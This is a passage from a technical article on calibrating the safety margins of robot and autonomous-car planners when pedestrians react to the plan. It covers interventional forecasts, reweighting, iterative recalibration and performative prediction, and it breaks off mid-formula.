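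The danger is that a model trained on recorded driving can mistake a driver's response for a cause. Suppose that 70% of pedestrians at a crossing yield. Drivers see this happening and accelerate in 90% of the cases in which the pedestrian yields, but in only 10% of those in which she keeps walking. Among the recorded cases with acceleration, the share of pedestrians who yielded is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. A model that learns this will forecast that she almost certainly yields if the car accelerates. But if the robot accelerates whatever she does, and this doesn't change her mind, 30% of pedestrians will walk on. (These numbers are invented.)

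Conformal calibration on the same recordings does not fix the problem. The forecast "she yields" is correct in 95% of the recorded accelerations, so a margin can reach 90% coverage by including most of the pedestrians who yield and none of those who walk on. If it does, coverage drops to about 66% when the robot accelerates on its own initiative.

The difference shows up in the formulas. Let y(t) be the pedestrian's position at time t and a(t) the car's action. The probability of a recorded episode is a product with two factors for each time step:

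P(y, a) = ∏ P(y(t) | past) · π_old(a(t) | past).

One factor describes how the pedestrian responds to what has happened so far, and the other how the driver does. Selecting the recordings that contain a particular path of the car keeps both factors, so it favors pedestrians whose behavior would have led the driver to take that path. If the robot instead follows the path regardless, only the pedestrian's factor remains:

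P(y | do(a)) = ∏ P(y(t) | past).

The notation "do", from the theory of causality, means that someone sets the action from outside. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) call such a forecast interventional, unlike the conditional forecast learned from observed plans. They demonstrated the difference with two simulated cars approaching the same point. Both start 15 m from it, the human's at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s, so the human would get there first and has the right of way. The robot plans to accelerate hard to 10 m/s.

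The conditional forecast was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide, because in the data a slower car normally accelerated like that only when the other car was already braking. When Tang and colleagues forced the robot to carry out the plan in 10,000 simulated runs, the human did not always yield, and when he did, he braked much later than forecast. A planner relying on the conditional forecast would have judged the maneuver safe.

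Tang and colleagues also proposed a test that needs only recorded data. Other road users cannot react to something the robot has not done yet, so the later part of its plan should not improve a forecast of their earlier motion. They split a six-second robot path into three parts and used the Shapley value to measure how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The Shapley value averages the improvement from adding a part over all combinations of the other parts.

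The test was applied to Trajectron++, a forecasting model that can take the robot's path as an input, on the nuScenes driving dataset. On average, the three parts of the path reduced the forecast error at the end of the two seconds by 3.3, 1.2 and 1.1 cm. The second and third reductions should have been zero. They came from one channel in the network that summarized the whole path before the forecast began, and blocking that channel removed them.

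The flawed version would have done better on an ordinary accuracy test. On a score based on the likelihood of the true path, it beat a model without the robot's plan by 13.4%, while the corrected version beat that model by 4.8%. The flawed version predicts recordings better because a driver's later actions contain information about what other people did earlier. A planner can't use that information, because it has to choose its actions before anyone has reacted to them.

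Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a driver may wave a pedestrian across and then brake. If the recording does not contain the wave, a model will treat the braking as the reason she crossed, even if it processes everything in the right order. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that conditioning a model on an action does not by itself identify how the world would respond to an action nobody chose. Tang and colleagues add that a model can be wrong about plans unlike any in its training data, and they recommend a detector for such plans.

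The safest calibration data come from episodes in which the robot chose its plan the same way it will in deployment. Using the same selection procedure also matters because a planner that compares many candidates tends to choose one whose forecast happens to be too optimistic. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore calibrates a lower bound on the clearance of the selected path, and requires the same selection procedure in calibration and deployment. Its guarantee also requires that the calibration results do not affect the selection, so the circularity returns if a planner uses the bound to pick a different path.

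### A separate margin for each kind of plan

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*, let the margin depend on the plan as well as the forecast. Their network forecasts the pedestrian's path from the current positions and the car's planned controls. They divide the possible inputs into regions, such as ranges of planned speed, and calibrate a separate margin in each, so a plan to cross at 14 m/s gets a margin calibrated on data from fast driving.

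Inside a region, the new policy may still favor different inputs from the old one. Wang and colleagues handle this by raising the quantile, in four steps:

1. They assume that the distribution of errors for a given input x stays the same when the policy changes, so that only the frequency of the inputs shifts.
2. They assume that similar inputs have similar error distributions. For any x and x′ in a region, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most L‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant.
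3. If Δ is the largest distance between two inputs in the region, then any two of its error distributions differ by at most δ = LΔ. The old and new policies both produce mixtures of these distributions, so the two mixtures also differ by at most δ.
4. Coverage can therefore fall by at most δ. To keep a failure level of γ, the planner takes the quantile at 1 − γ + δ instead of 1 − γ.

Suppose the failure level is 15%, as in their experiments, and L is 0.1 per m/s. In a region that spans 0.5 m/s, δ is 0.05, so the planner uses the 90% quantile instead of the 85%. If δ reaches 0.15, the method has no usable quantile. Smaller regions reduce δ, but each contains fewer calibration samples.

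The assumption that errors for a given input do not change with the policy may fail for the conditional forecast, whose input includes the car's future controls. If the car in the calibration data adjusted those controls in response to the pedestrian during the run, the recorded errors for a plan differ from the errors that occur when the robot commits to that plan. The assumption is safer if the data come from runs in which the car carried out control sequences fixed in advance.

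### Solving for the plan and the margin together

A region-specific margin jumps when a small change to the plan crosses a boundary between regions, but standard solvers need constraints that change smoothly. Wang and colleagues therefore use two nested loops.

The outer loop looks up the margins for the region that contains the current plan. With these margins held fixed, the inner loop improves the plan. It replaces the car's dynamics, the forecast and the distance constraint with linear approximations near the current plan, solves the resulting easier problem, and repeats this until the plan stops improving. The outer loop then looks up the margins for the new plan and does one of three things:

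- If the new plan violates its own margins, the solver rejects it and returns the previous plan.
- If the new margins are at least as large as the old ones and the plan still satisfies them, the solver stops. Larger margins only remove options, so the plan remains locally optimal.
- Otherwise the solver goes around again, until the improvement becomes negligible.

So the returned plan has passed a check against its own margins, unlike the last plan in Huang and colleagues' loop. But the solver needs a safe starting plan, because it may have to return that plan.

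The researchers tested the planner in simulations of a car approaching a crosswalk with one, five or nine pedestrians, with 200 runs per setting. They simulated the pedestrians with a social force model, which treats people as particles pushed by forces from the vehicle and their destination. The baseline used adaptive conformal prediction. The results below are for simple linear vehicle dynamics.

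| Pedestrians | Success, region-wise | Success, adaptive | Speed, region-wise | Speed, adaptive | Solving time, region-wise | Solving time, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 12.5 m/s | 9.6 m/s | 105 ms | 22 ms |
| 5 | 99.5% | 92.5% | 8.4 m/s | 7.0 m/s | 110 ms | 36 ms |
| 9 | 100% | 93.5% | 7.4 m/s | 6.4 m/s | 117 ms | 40 ms |

The region-wise planner was safer and faster on the road. With nine pedestrians, the baseline failed in 13 of 200 runs and the region-wise planner in none, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Zero failures in 200 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

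It is less clear that the margins caused the difference. With wind resistance added to the vehicle model, the adaptive baseline also succeeded in all 200 runs at every crowd size, though it remained slower. At 7 m/s the wind slows the car by only about 4%, and the way the baseline sets its margins doesn't explain why that would eliminate 13 failures. The baseline also used a different solver, because its original formulation requires a convex problem.

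A better test of the margins is the experiment in which Wang and colleagues varied L within their own planner. With L = 0, which amounts to ordinary conformal prediction in each region, about 3.5% of runs ended in a collision. Raising L reduced this to 0.3%. Making the regions larger increased collisions, because it mixed data from slow driving with the errors at 14 to 15 m/s, which shrank the margin for fast driving.

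The guarantee is much weaker than these success rates. It allows a 15% failure probability at each time step, and a crossing takes dozens of steps. Frequent replanning, harmless misses and the behavior of the simulated pedestrians must explain much of the near-perfect record. The pedestrians followed the same model in training, calibration and testing, so the method has so far been given the same kind of easy test as Huang and colleagues' loop.

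The solver also took longer than the 100 ms control period, averaging 117 ms with nine pedestrians, and a separate timing experiment gave 226 ms. A simulator can pause while the solver finishes, but a car moving at 7.4 m/s travels 0.87 m in 117 ms. Wang and colleagues consider about 100 ms fast enough for a high-level planner that leaves steering and braking to a faster controller. In that case, the planning period has to be longer than the slowest solve, and the safety distance has to allow for how far the car and pedestrians move during that period.

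### A pedestrian who switches from yielding to crossing

The assumption that similar plans produce similar errors is plausible in an open corridor, where a person gives a little more room as the robot comes a little closer. It is less plausible at a crosswalk, where a pedestrian decides whether to step out or wait. A slightly slower car can change that decision and lead to a very different path.

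Suppose that 90% of pedestrians wait if the car plans to approach at 4.5 m/s, but only 10% wait at 4 m/s. Suppose also that the network forecasts waiting at both speeds, and that everyone who crosses ends up far outside the margin. The share of large errors rises from 10% to 90% as the planned speed drops by 0.5 m/s, so L must be at least 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 per m/s. To keep δ below 0.15, each region would have to span less than 0.1 m/s. The car's speed in these tests ranges from 0 to 15 m/s, so it would take about 160 regions to cover the planned speed for one step, and a plan contains a separate speed for each step.

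If the engineers miss the switch and use a small L, coverage can fall far below 90%. For example, if the old policy mostly drove at 4.5 m/s, a 90% margin for the region would cover the people who wait. A new policy that drives at 4 m/s would fall into the same region and get about the same margin, but its coverage would be close to 10%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the shift can be sharp at such decision points. They suggest using the largest L everywhere, which makes the car more cautious, or a different L for each region. With the second option, the regions around the switch would often have no finite margin, so the planner would have to avoid them by clearly slowing down or clearly going first. Or it could forecast both outcomes and stay clear of both paths. A network that learned to switch its forecast at the right speed would also help, because L depends on the forecast errors,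 not on the behavior itself.

In practice, the switch is hard to find. Wang and colleagues propose estimating L from operational data or deriving it from physical limits on how people move. But an estimate from data can't reveal a jump between two speeds that the car never tried, and physical limits don't rule out a jump, because a pedestrian can change her mind in an instant. Engineers would need test runs at closely spaced speeds, preferably in random order, to see where the errors jump.

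### Reweighting data from the old policy

Reweighting needs neither a simulator nor an assumption about similar plans. It starts from recorded episodes under the old policy and gives more weight to those that the new policy would have produced more often. The formula for a recorded episode shows how to compute the weight. The pedestrian responds to a given past in the same way under both policies, so her factors cancel when we divide the probability of an episode under the new policy by its probability under the old one:

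w = ∏ π_new(a(t) | past) / π_old(a(t) | past).

This is the likelihood ratio. It contains only the robot's own action probabilities, which its software can record. The driver's factor, which biased the conditional forecast, cancels out.

Weighted conformal prediction then replaces the ordinary quantile with a weighted one. It counts each old score in proportion to its w and treats the new run's unknown score as infinite, with that run's own weight. The margin is the smallest r such that scores up to r make up at least 90% of the total weight. If all weights are equal and there are 99 old runs, the margin is again the 90th smallest score.

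Suppose the old policy passed close to the pedestrian in 50 of 500 recorded crossings, and the new one would do so half the time. Each close pass gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and every other crossing gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The close passes now make up half the total weight, which matches the new policy's rate. But because the 50 close passes count for so much, the 500 crossings give only about as much precision as 180 equally weighted ones.

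The data can't be corrected simply by drawing an action at random from the new policy for each recorded crossing and keeping the crossing if that action matches the recorded one. With the numbers above, this keeps half of the close passes and half of the others, so close passes still make up 10% of the data. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) shows that such selection generally gives too little coverage, and draws the actions from a distribution proportional to π_new/π_old instead. In the example, this would keep 90 crossings, half of them close passes.

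The same paper lists the conditions for learning about a new policy from old data. No unrecorded factor can influence both the action and the outcome. This holds when software chose the actions at random, with probabilities based on recorded inputs, but it probably fails for human drivers, who react to eye contact and gestures. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take, a condition called overlap.

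Many planners violate the overlap condition. A model predictive controller normally computes one best action, so in a given situation the old and new policies either produce the same action or have no actions in common. In the worked example, the car kept a 2 m margin in every recorded crossing, so the engineers have no crossings at 0.5 m to reweight, however many they recorded.

### What happens over many steps

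Even with overlap, the weights become extreme in long episodes. Suppose that at every step the old policy brakes with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.7. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.4 if the car brakes and by 0.6 if it does not. After 20 steps, 1,000 recorded episodes are equivalent to about 51 equally weighted ones, and after 50 steps they are equivalent to less than one.

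*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found a similar problem outside robotics. On its engineering data, weighted conformal prediction abstained on up to 76% of the points. It abstained slightly more often with exact weights than with estimated ones, so the cause was the small effective sample size rather than errors in the estimated weights.

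Weighting the new run is also difficult because the weight is needed before the run takes place. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) gives this as a reason to avoid weights for whole trajectories when only the starting state is known. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024) sample trajectories from a learned model of the other agents to look for the largest weight among the trajectories that the prediction region could contain. They then use that weight for the new run. This is conservative because a larger weight puts more probability on the infinite score, which cannot shrink the region.

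Earlier methods, such as the one for single decisions in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), also had to estimate the weights, because they predicted an outcome without the action that led to it. Kuipers and colleagues avoid this by predicting the robot's actions together with everyone's paths, so the weight depends only on the two known policies. They then drop the actions and keep the region for the paths.

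Tests of the method used two simulated environments and a 95% coverage target. In one environment, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and one of them, the ego agent, changed its policy by choosing "down" more often. Coverage from ordinary conformal prediction was already below the target when the extra probability of "down" was 10%. The reweighted regions met the target up to an extra probability of 20%, then fell somewhat below it because the search underestimated the largest weight. In up to 6.6% of test cases, the region was infinite and therefore unusable, so a planner would need some other safe action.

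The other environment was a race between three small cars, in which the ego car took random actions more often than before. With the largest change, ordinary conformal prediction achieved 93.0% coverage and the reweighted method 95.5%. The reweighted region was about 6% larger than one calibrated directly on data from the new policy. The predictions extended only four time steps ahead, though, and the opponents followed prescribed lines around the track. The region also included the ego car's own position, so much of the shift probably came from that car rather than from the opponents' reactions to it. Kuipers and colleagues report that larger changes of policy can make the regions infinite in this environment too.

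The landmark experiment is therefore better evidence that reweighting can handle reactions, since the other agents observed the ego agent and chose their actions in response. But the braking example shows that the method can fail within 20 steps. The largest possible weight in that example is 1.4²⁰, or about 837. With 1,000 recorded episodes whose weights average 1, a new run with that weight would make up 46% of the total weight. If the search finds such a run, the margin is infinite for any target above 54%.

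Cherenson and Panagou (2026) point out in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* that this coverage holds only on average over calibration sets, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

The simple weights also assume that the calibration scores did not influence the new policy, which is false if the scores set its margin. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) discusses weights that account for this influence but notes that they are hard to compute in high dimensions. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) finds that weighting each sample separately can fail in this situation, and proposes a faster approximation to the correct weights. An easier option, given enough data, is to use one part to choose the policy and another to calculate its required margin.

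Randomizing once per crossing can also avoid the product over time steps. Suppose that the car keeps a 1 m margin in a random 10% of 1,000 crossings and 2 m in the rest. Calibrating for a policy that always keeps 1 m gives each of the 100 crossings at 1 m a weight of 10 and the others a weight of zero. The result is exactly the margin that ordinary conformal prediction would compute from those 100 crossings. The same 100 crossings can also be used to check a simulator, which should give a similar margin when the simulated car keeps 1 m. The recorded crossings still contain no data for a policy that keeps 0.5 m.

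## Recalibrating between deployments until plan and margin settle

The most direct way to find out how pedestrians react to a 0.5 m margin is to drive with one. Iterative recalibration does this in rounds: the engineers deploy a policy, record how people react, recalibrate on the recordings and deploy again. The procedure that Binny and Dixit propose goes like this:

1. Plan with a margin r and keep it fixed for a whole batch of episodes.
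2. Take the largest forecast error in each episode of that batch and compute the usual conformal quantile. This is an estimate of the required margin T(r).
3. If the estimate is within a chosen tolerance of r, stop.
4. Otherwise move the margin toward the estimate. The new margin is (1 − w)r + wT(r), where w is a smoothing weight between 0 and 1. With w = 1, the estimate simply replaces the old margin.
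5. Plan with the new margin and start again with a fresh batch.

Each calibration is valid only for the policy of its own round.

In the worked example, T(r) = 0.9 − 0.2r and the engineers start at 2 m. Without smoothing, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Margin used | Margin required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 m | 0.500 m | large enough |
| 2 | 0.500 m | 0.800 m | 0.300 m too small |
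| 3 | 0.800 m | 0.740 m | large enough |
| 4 | 0.740 m | 0.752 m | 0.012 m too small |
| 5 | 0.752 m | 0.7496 m | large enough |

The margins approach the fixed point of 0.75 m, where 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.75 is again 0.75. Each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by −0.2, and the minus sign makes the margins alternate between too large and too small. The error is negligible in round 4, but in round 2 the car drives a whole batch of crossings with a margin 30 cm too small.

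With real data, the margin never settles exactly, because each batch gives a slightly different quantile. Near the fixed point, the margin will be a little too small about half the time. A sensible last step is therefore to drive one more batch with the final margin and count the misses. If there are 16 or fewer in 250 crossings, the engineers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%. If they then use this batch to update the margin, the result no longer applies to the car they deploy.

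### When recalibration makes things worse

Suppose that the pedestrian reacts more strongly:

T(r) = 1.8 − 1.4r.

The fixed point is still 0.75 m, and this time the engineers start only 5 cm away, at 0.8 m. The required margin is 0.68 m, so they switch to that. The next margins are 0.848, 0.613 and 0.942 m. Each round multiplies the difference from the fixed point by −1.4, so the car alternates between too much caution and too little, and the error grows. After a few more rounds the formula gives a negative number. A margin can't be less than zero, so from then on the car alternates between 0 and 1.8 m.

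Averaging the old and new margins equally (w = 0.5) fixes this:

new r = 0.5r + 0.5(1.8 − 1.4r) = 0.9 − 0.2r.

This happens to be the formula from the first example, so the margins go from 0.8 to 0.74, 0.752 and 0.7496 m. The pedestrian is as reactive as before, but the car now changes its behavior in smaller steps. The 0.74 m round still undercovers because its margin is 2.4 cm short of the required 0.764 m.

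For any straight line with slope s, each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 1 − w(1 − s). The margins converge if this factor lies between −1 and 1. With a slope of −1.4, they converge for any weight below 0.83. If the slope is above 1, the factor is above 1 for every weight, so smoothing can't help. The slope would exceed 1 if a hesitant car confused people so much that each extra metre of margin added more than a metre to the forecast errors.

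Smoothing can also prevent rounds in which the margin is too small. In the first example, starting from 2 m and averaging the old and newly calibrated margins equally gives 1.25, 0.95, 0.83 and 0.78 m, each large enough for the behavior it produces. Each update now multiplies the margin's distance from 0.75 m by +0.4, so the margin approaches that value from above without crossing it. Convergence is slower, however, and after four updates the margin is still 3 cm too large, whereas the unsmoothed margin was within 2 mm.

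To choose w, the engineers need an estimate of the slope. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that if the feedback is linear, two consecutive updates are enough to identify its strength and the stable point. Here, deploying with a margin of 0.8 m led to a required margin of 0.68 m, and deploying with 0.68 m led to 0.848 m. The slope is therefore 0.168/(−0.12) = −1.4, which gives a fixed point of 0.75 m. Sampling error makes the slope less accurate. If the two estimates of the required margin are off by 3 cm in opposite directions, the slope is off by 0.5. Data from earlier rounds can also help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) finds that retraining on data from several past deployments converges better than retraining on the latest alone.

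### The contraction theorem

Binny and Dixit prove convergence without assuming a straight line. They split each round into two links and limit how strongly each one passes on a change:

- Changing the margin from q₁ to q₂ changes the distribution of trajectories by at most L_MPC · |q₁ − q₂|.
- Changing the distribution of trajectories by an amount W changes the calibrated margin by at most L_CP · W.

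The proof measures the change in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that trajectories must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the product L_MPC · L_CP is below 1, a full round shrinks the distance between any two distributions to at most that fraction of its previous value. Such a map is a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated rounds converge to it from any start. In the first example the factor is 0.2. The proof covers unsmoothed updates with unlimited data, but averaging preserves the contraction because it replaces a factor of δ by at most 1 − w + wδ, which is still below 1.

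The argument comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies predictions that influence what they predict, such as a bank's forecasts of who will default. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It proves that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, where ε measures how strongly the data react to the model, β how quickly the gradient of the loss changes, and γ how sharply the loss curves upward. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges.

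This theorem doesn't cover margins directly. The 90% quantile minimizes a loss in which each metre by which an error exceeds the margin counts nine times as much as each metre by which it falls below. That loss consists of two straight lines, so it has no curvature and γ is zero. Binny and Dixit instead assume that the calibrated margin changes smoothly with the data, and argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild conditions.

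That is true if every forecast error changes by about the same amount. But the Wasserstein distance is an average, so it can be small even when a few errors change a lot. Suppose the largest error is 0.2 m in 90% of crossings and 1.2 m in the rest, so the 90% quantile is 0.2 m. If one pedestrian in a hundred steps out instead of waiting and the forecast error for her rises by a metre, the average error rises by 1 cm but the quantile jumps to 1.2 m. L_CP would then have to be at least 100. Quantiles are this unstable whenever few errors fall near the margin, which is likely where people either wait or cross.

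The assumption about the planner can also fail. Binny and Dixit justify it for a strongly convex cost and constraints that vary without abrupt switching. A car that can pass a pedestrian on either side may switch sides after a tiny change in the margin. L_MPC also has to cover the reactions of everyone else.

With abrupt reactions, there may be no fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The same can happen to a margin. Suppose the pedestrian needs a margin of 1 m if the car keeps less than 0.75 m, and only 0.5 m otherwise. Plain recalibration alternates between 0.5 and 1 m, and equal averaging ends up alternating between about 0.67 and 0.83 m. Safety requires only r ≥ T(r). A fixed point satisfies this, but so does every margin from 0.75 m upward in this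 example, so the engineers could stop at 0.83 m.

### Two vehicles and three vehicles

Binny and Dixit tested the procedure in their simulation of vehicles crossing a circular area. They compared one-time calibration with two iterative versions, one of which also retrained the forecasting model in every round. Each method used 1,000 runs to train the forecaster and 1,000 to calibrate it. One-time calibration used all its calibration runs at once, while the iterative versions split them into four rounds of 250. The version that retrained the forecaster also split its training runs into four batches of 250.

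With two vehicles, only the ego agent used a margin. The target was a miss rate of at most 15%, and success meant reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision. These are the results over 200 test runs:

| Method | Misses | Collisions | Success | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | 6.10 s |
| One-time calibration | 0.30% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 7.64 s |
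| Iterative | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 6.67 s |
| Iterative, forecaster retrained | 4.10% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 6.83 s |

Recalibration brought the miss rate close to the target and eliminated most of the deadlocks that the overcautious one-time margin had caused. But it also led to one collision in 200 runs, or three with the retrained forecaster.

With three vehicles, all of them planned with margins, and the target was 10%:

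| Method | Misses | Collisions | Success | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 35.17% | 24.5% | 8.72 s |
| One-time calibration | 40.40% | 2.33% | 88.5% | 11.04 s |
| Iterative | 11.03% | 1.00% | 87.5% | 13.29 s |
| Iterative, forecaster retrained | 7.10% | 0.00% | 97.0% | 11.90 s |

Recalibration cut the miss rate from 40.40% to 11.03%, which is within sampling error of the target. But it didn't get more vehicles to their goals, and trips took longer. Retraining the forecaster improved both the miss rate and the success rate, probably because a forecaster trained on the new behavior makes smaller errors, so the vehicles can keep smaller margins. The contraction theorem doesn't cover retraining, because it assumes the forecaster stays the same from round to round.

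Binny and Dixit probably counted the share of runs with any miss at a given look-ahead step, although their definition of a miss reads like a count of individual forecasts. They list miss rates separately for each of the ten steps, and with two vehicles every rate is a multiple of 0.5%, or one run in 200. If so, the miss rates are directly comparable with the targets, and 0.30% against a target of 15% is real excess caution. However, the figures in the tables average over the ten steps, so the share of runs with a miss in at least one step may be higher.

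The results by round, for the version with a fixed forecaster, show what happened on the way:

| Round | Misses, two vehicles | Collisions, two vehicles | Misses, three vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.0% | 40.90% | 2.00% |
| 2 | 16.60% | 6.5% | 9.78% | 1.50% |
| 3 | 12.25% | 2.5% | 11.90% | 2.33% |
| 4 | 12.35% | 0.5% | 11.03% | 1.00% |

The two-vehicle case follows the pattern of the worked example. The margin in round 1 was much too large, the next was slightly too small, and the collision rate rose from zero to 6.5% before falling again. Those 13 collisions happened in a simulator, but collecting the same data on a road would involve real collisions.

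### A fixed point that did not hold

With three vehicles, the fixed-forecaster version met its stopping rule after four rounds. When Binny and Dixit kept running it, the margins began to change again, and they concluded that the fixed point was unstable. The 11.03% therefore comes from the fourth round of a system that had not settled. The second round was probably the best, with a miss rate of 9.78% and the highest success rate, 89.5%.

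They used a smoothing weight of 0.9, which does little to help convergence. For a single margin with linear feedback, it moves the lower limit of the slopes that converge from −1 to only about −1.2. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 also led to oscillation after the stopping point, and the oscillation was more pronounced with larger weights. Some of the oscillation may be sampling error. With 250 runs per round and a 90% target, the coverage of a calibrated margin has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points even when no agents react.

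Another possible cause is that all three vehicles updated their margins at once. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) analyzes several learners that retrain simultaneously and influence each other's data. It proves that they converge if the matrix of influence strengths has a spectral radius (largest absolute eigenvalue) below 1. Suppose that each of two cars needs 0.6 m less margin for every extra metre of its own margin and 0.5 m less for every extra metre of the other car's. Either car would converge if it updated alone, since 0.6 is below 1. When both update together, the spectral radius is 1.1 and their errors can grow. If both start 10 cm too high, each ends up 11 cm too low, then 12.1 cm too high. A company that recalibrates a whole fleet overnight could have this problem if its cars often meet each other.

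Binny and Dixit's text describes stopping when the smoothed margin changes by less than the tolerance. With a weight of 0.2, the smoothed margin moves only a fifth of the way to the required one, so a change of 0.1 can correspond to a gap of 0.5. Their pseudocode avoids this problem by comparing the margin in use with the newly calibrated one. Even then, a small gap in one round doesn't show that the next few rounds will stay close, so some extra rounds in simulation are worth running.

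### How much data the feedback costs

Binny and Dixit don't analyze how many episodes the procedure needs, but Mahrous and Di Pietro analyze this for prediction in general. They assume the total variation distance between the data produced by two predictors is at most L times the distance between the predictors, where L is the sensitivity of the environment.

Their transfer theorem bounds coverage when retraining stops a distance e short of the stable predictor. The engineers freeze the predictor, collect new data and calibrate on them, which gives the frozen predictor at least 90% coverage on average over calibration sets. Moving from the distribution of the new data to the stable distribution changes the probability of any event by at most Le, so coverage at the stable point is at least 0.9 − Le. With L = 0.5 and e = 0.1, that is 85%. In their simulations, coverage stayed above the bound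 and depended almost entirely on the product Le when Le was below 0.3.

An engineer who keeps using the frozen predictor doesn't need the correction, because the calibration data come from that predictor. But this model assumes that people react only to the predictor, not to the prediction set. People do react to a robot's margin, so the engineer should use the final batch to check a margin rather than to set one.

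Sampling error matters more when there is feedback. Mahrous and Di Pietro compare two environments in which the probability of an outcome is a + Lθ and a + δ + Lθ, where θ is the predicted probability. For any given prediction, these probabilities differ only by δ, but the stable predictions, a/(1 − L) and (a + δ)/(1 − L), differ by δ/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, a δ of 0.1 percentage points makes the stable predictions differ by 1 percentage point.

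To compensate, the engineers have to estimate everything 1/(1 − L) times as precisely. Because precision grows only with the square root of the number of samples, they need on the order of 1/(1 − L)² times as much data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 4 times as much at L = 0.5, about 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. In the simulations, getting within 2 percentage points of the target took roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97 samples, which at L = 0.5 is about 2.6 times the number needed without feedback.

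At L = 1 the factor becomes infinite. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no method with a finite number of samples can guarantee, in every such environment, both the target coverage at the stable point and a prediction set that excludes something. The proof again uses two environments that look alike. Suppose a system predicts the probability that a pedestrian crosses. In one town the true probability is always 0.1 percentage points above the prediction, up to a maximum of 99.9%, and in the other it is always 0.1 points below, down to a minimum of 0.1%.

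If the system predicts 50%, the true probability is 50.1% in one town and 49.9% in the other, and telling the towns apart reliably would take about half a million observations at that prediction. But each retraining raises the prediction slightly in the first town and lowers it slightly in the second. The only stable predictions are 99.9% in the first town and 0.1% in the second, so a useful prediction set has to be "crosses" in the first and "waits" in the second. Other predictions may reveal the difference sooner, but for any sample size, the gap between the towns can be so small that no method finds it.

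### Why strong feedback may still be manageable

The theorem is about the worst case among all environments with a given L, so a particular robot with strong feedback may still have a useful margin.

In the hard cases the feedback is positive: a higher prediction makes the outcome more likely, and errors accumulate. In the pedestrian example it is negative, because a larger margin reduces the margin required. An error of e in estimating T(r) moves the fixed point by e/(1 − s), where s is the slope of T. With a slope of −1.4, an error of 1 cm moves the fixed point by only 0.4 cm, although recalibration without smoothing diverges. With a slope of +0.9, the same error moves it by 10 cm. An engineer therefore can't determine how much data the robot needs from the strength of the reaction alone.

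The threshold of 1 also depends on how one measures the distance between predictors. In the proof, predictions and outcomes are both probabilities, so they share a scale. For a margin, a sensitivity of 0.5 per metre is the same as 0.005 per centimetre, so neither number can be meaningfully compared with 1. The slope of T can be, because its input and output are both in metres.

The robot also doesn't have to operate at a fixed point. With a 2 m margin, the car in the example covers at least 90% of crossings. The engineers can confirm this by counting misses at that margin, regardless of what would happen at other margins.

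They can also search for a smaller margin by bisection. If T falls continuously as r grows, every margin above the fixed point is large enough and every margin below it is too small. With T(r) = 1.8 − 1.4r and a range from 0 to 2 m, the engineers try 1 m, which is large enough, then 0.5 m, which is too small, and then 0.75 m. Eight deployments narrow the range to less than 1 cm regardless of the slope, provided each yields enough data to determine whether its margin is too small. However, some of these deployments fall short of the target coverage, possibly by a lot.

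*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) generalizes bisection to models with many parameters. The method needs roughly d log(1/ε) deployments for d parameters and an error of ε, and it works for any strength of feedback. It returns a stable mixture, which is a set of models from which the system draws one at random each time. A single stable model may not exist when feedback is strong, and may be computationally hard to find when it does. If the feedback is weak enough for the original theory to apply, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo had earlier proved, in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), that many ordinary learning algorithms also produce stable mixtures.

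This kind of stability guarantees little for a robot, because it means only that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. If the mixture alternates between a small and a large margin, some pedestrians will keep encountering the car when its margin is too small.

Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L in pilot deployments and, if L is too high, limiting how much the predictor can change decisions. A car, for example, could have a fixed speed limit near crossings, so that a smaller margin no longer makes it drive much faster. The limit might also make the pedestrian's reaction easier to measure.

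### Lowering the margin without undercovering on the way

Iterative recalibration can put people at risk in its early rounds even if it later converges. Performative risk control, which Li and colleagues apply to credit decisions, aims to keep the risk below a limit at every update. It starts from a threshold known to be safe and moves the threshold only in the riskier direction, in steps small enough for the data to justify.

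Applied to a margin, it would work as follows. The car starts at 2 m, and the engineers assume that no forecast error exceeds this. From crossings recorded at the current margin, they look for the smallest new margin r for which

share of errors above r + confidence width + τ(current margin − r) ≤ 10%.

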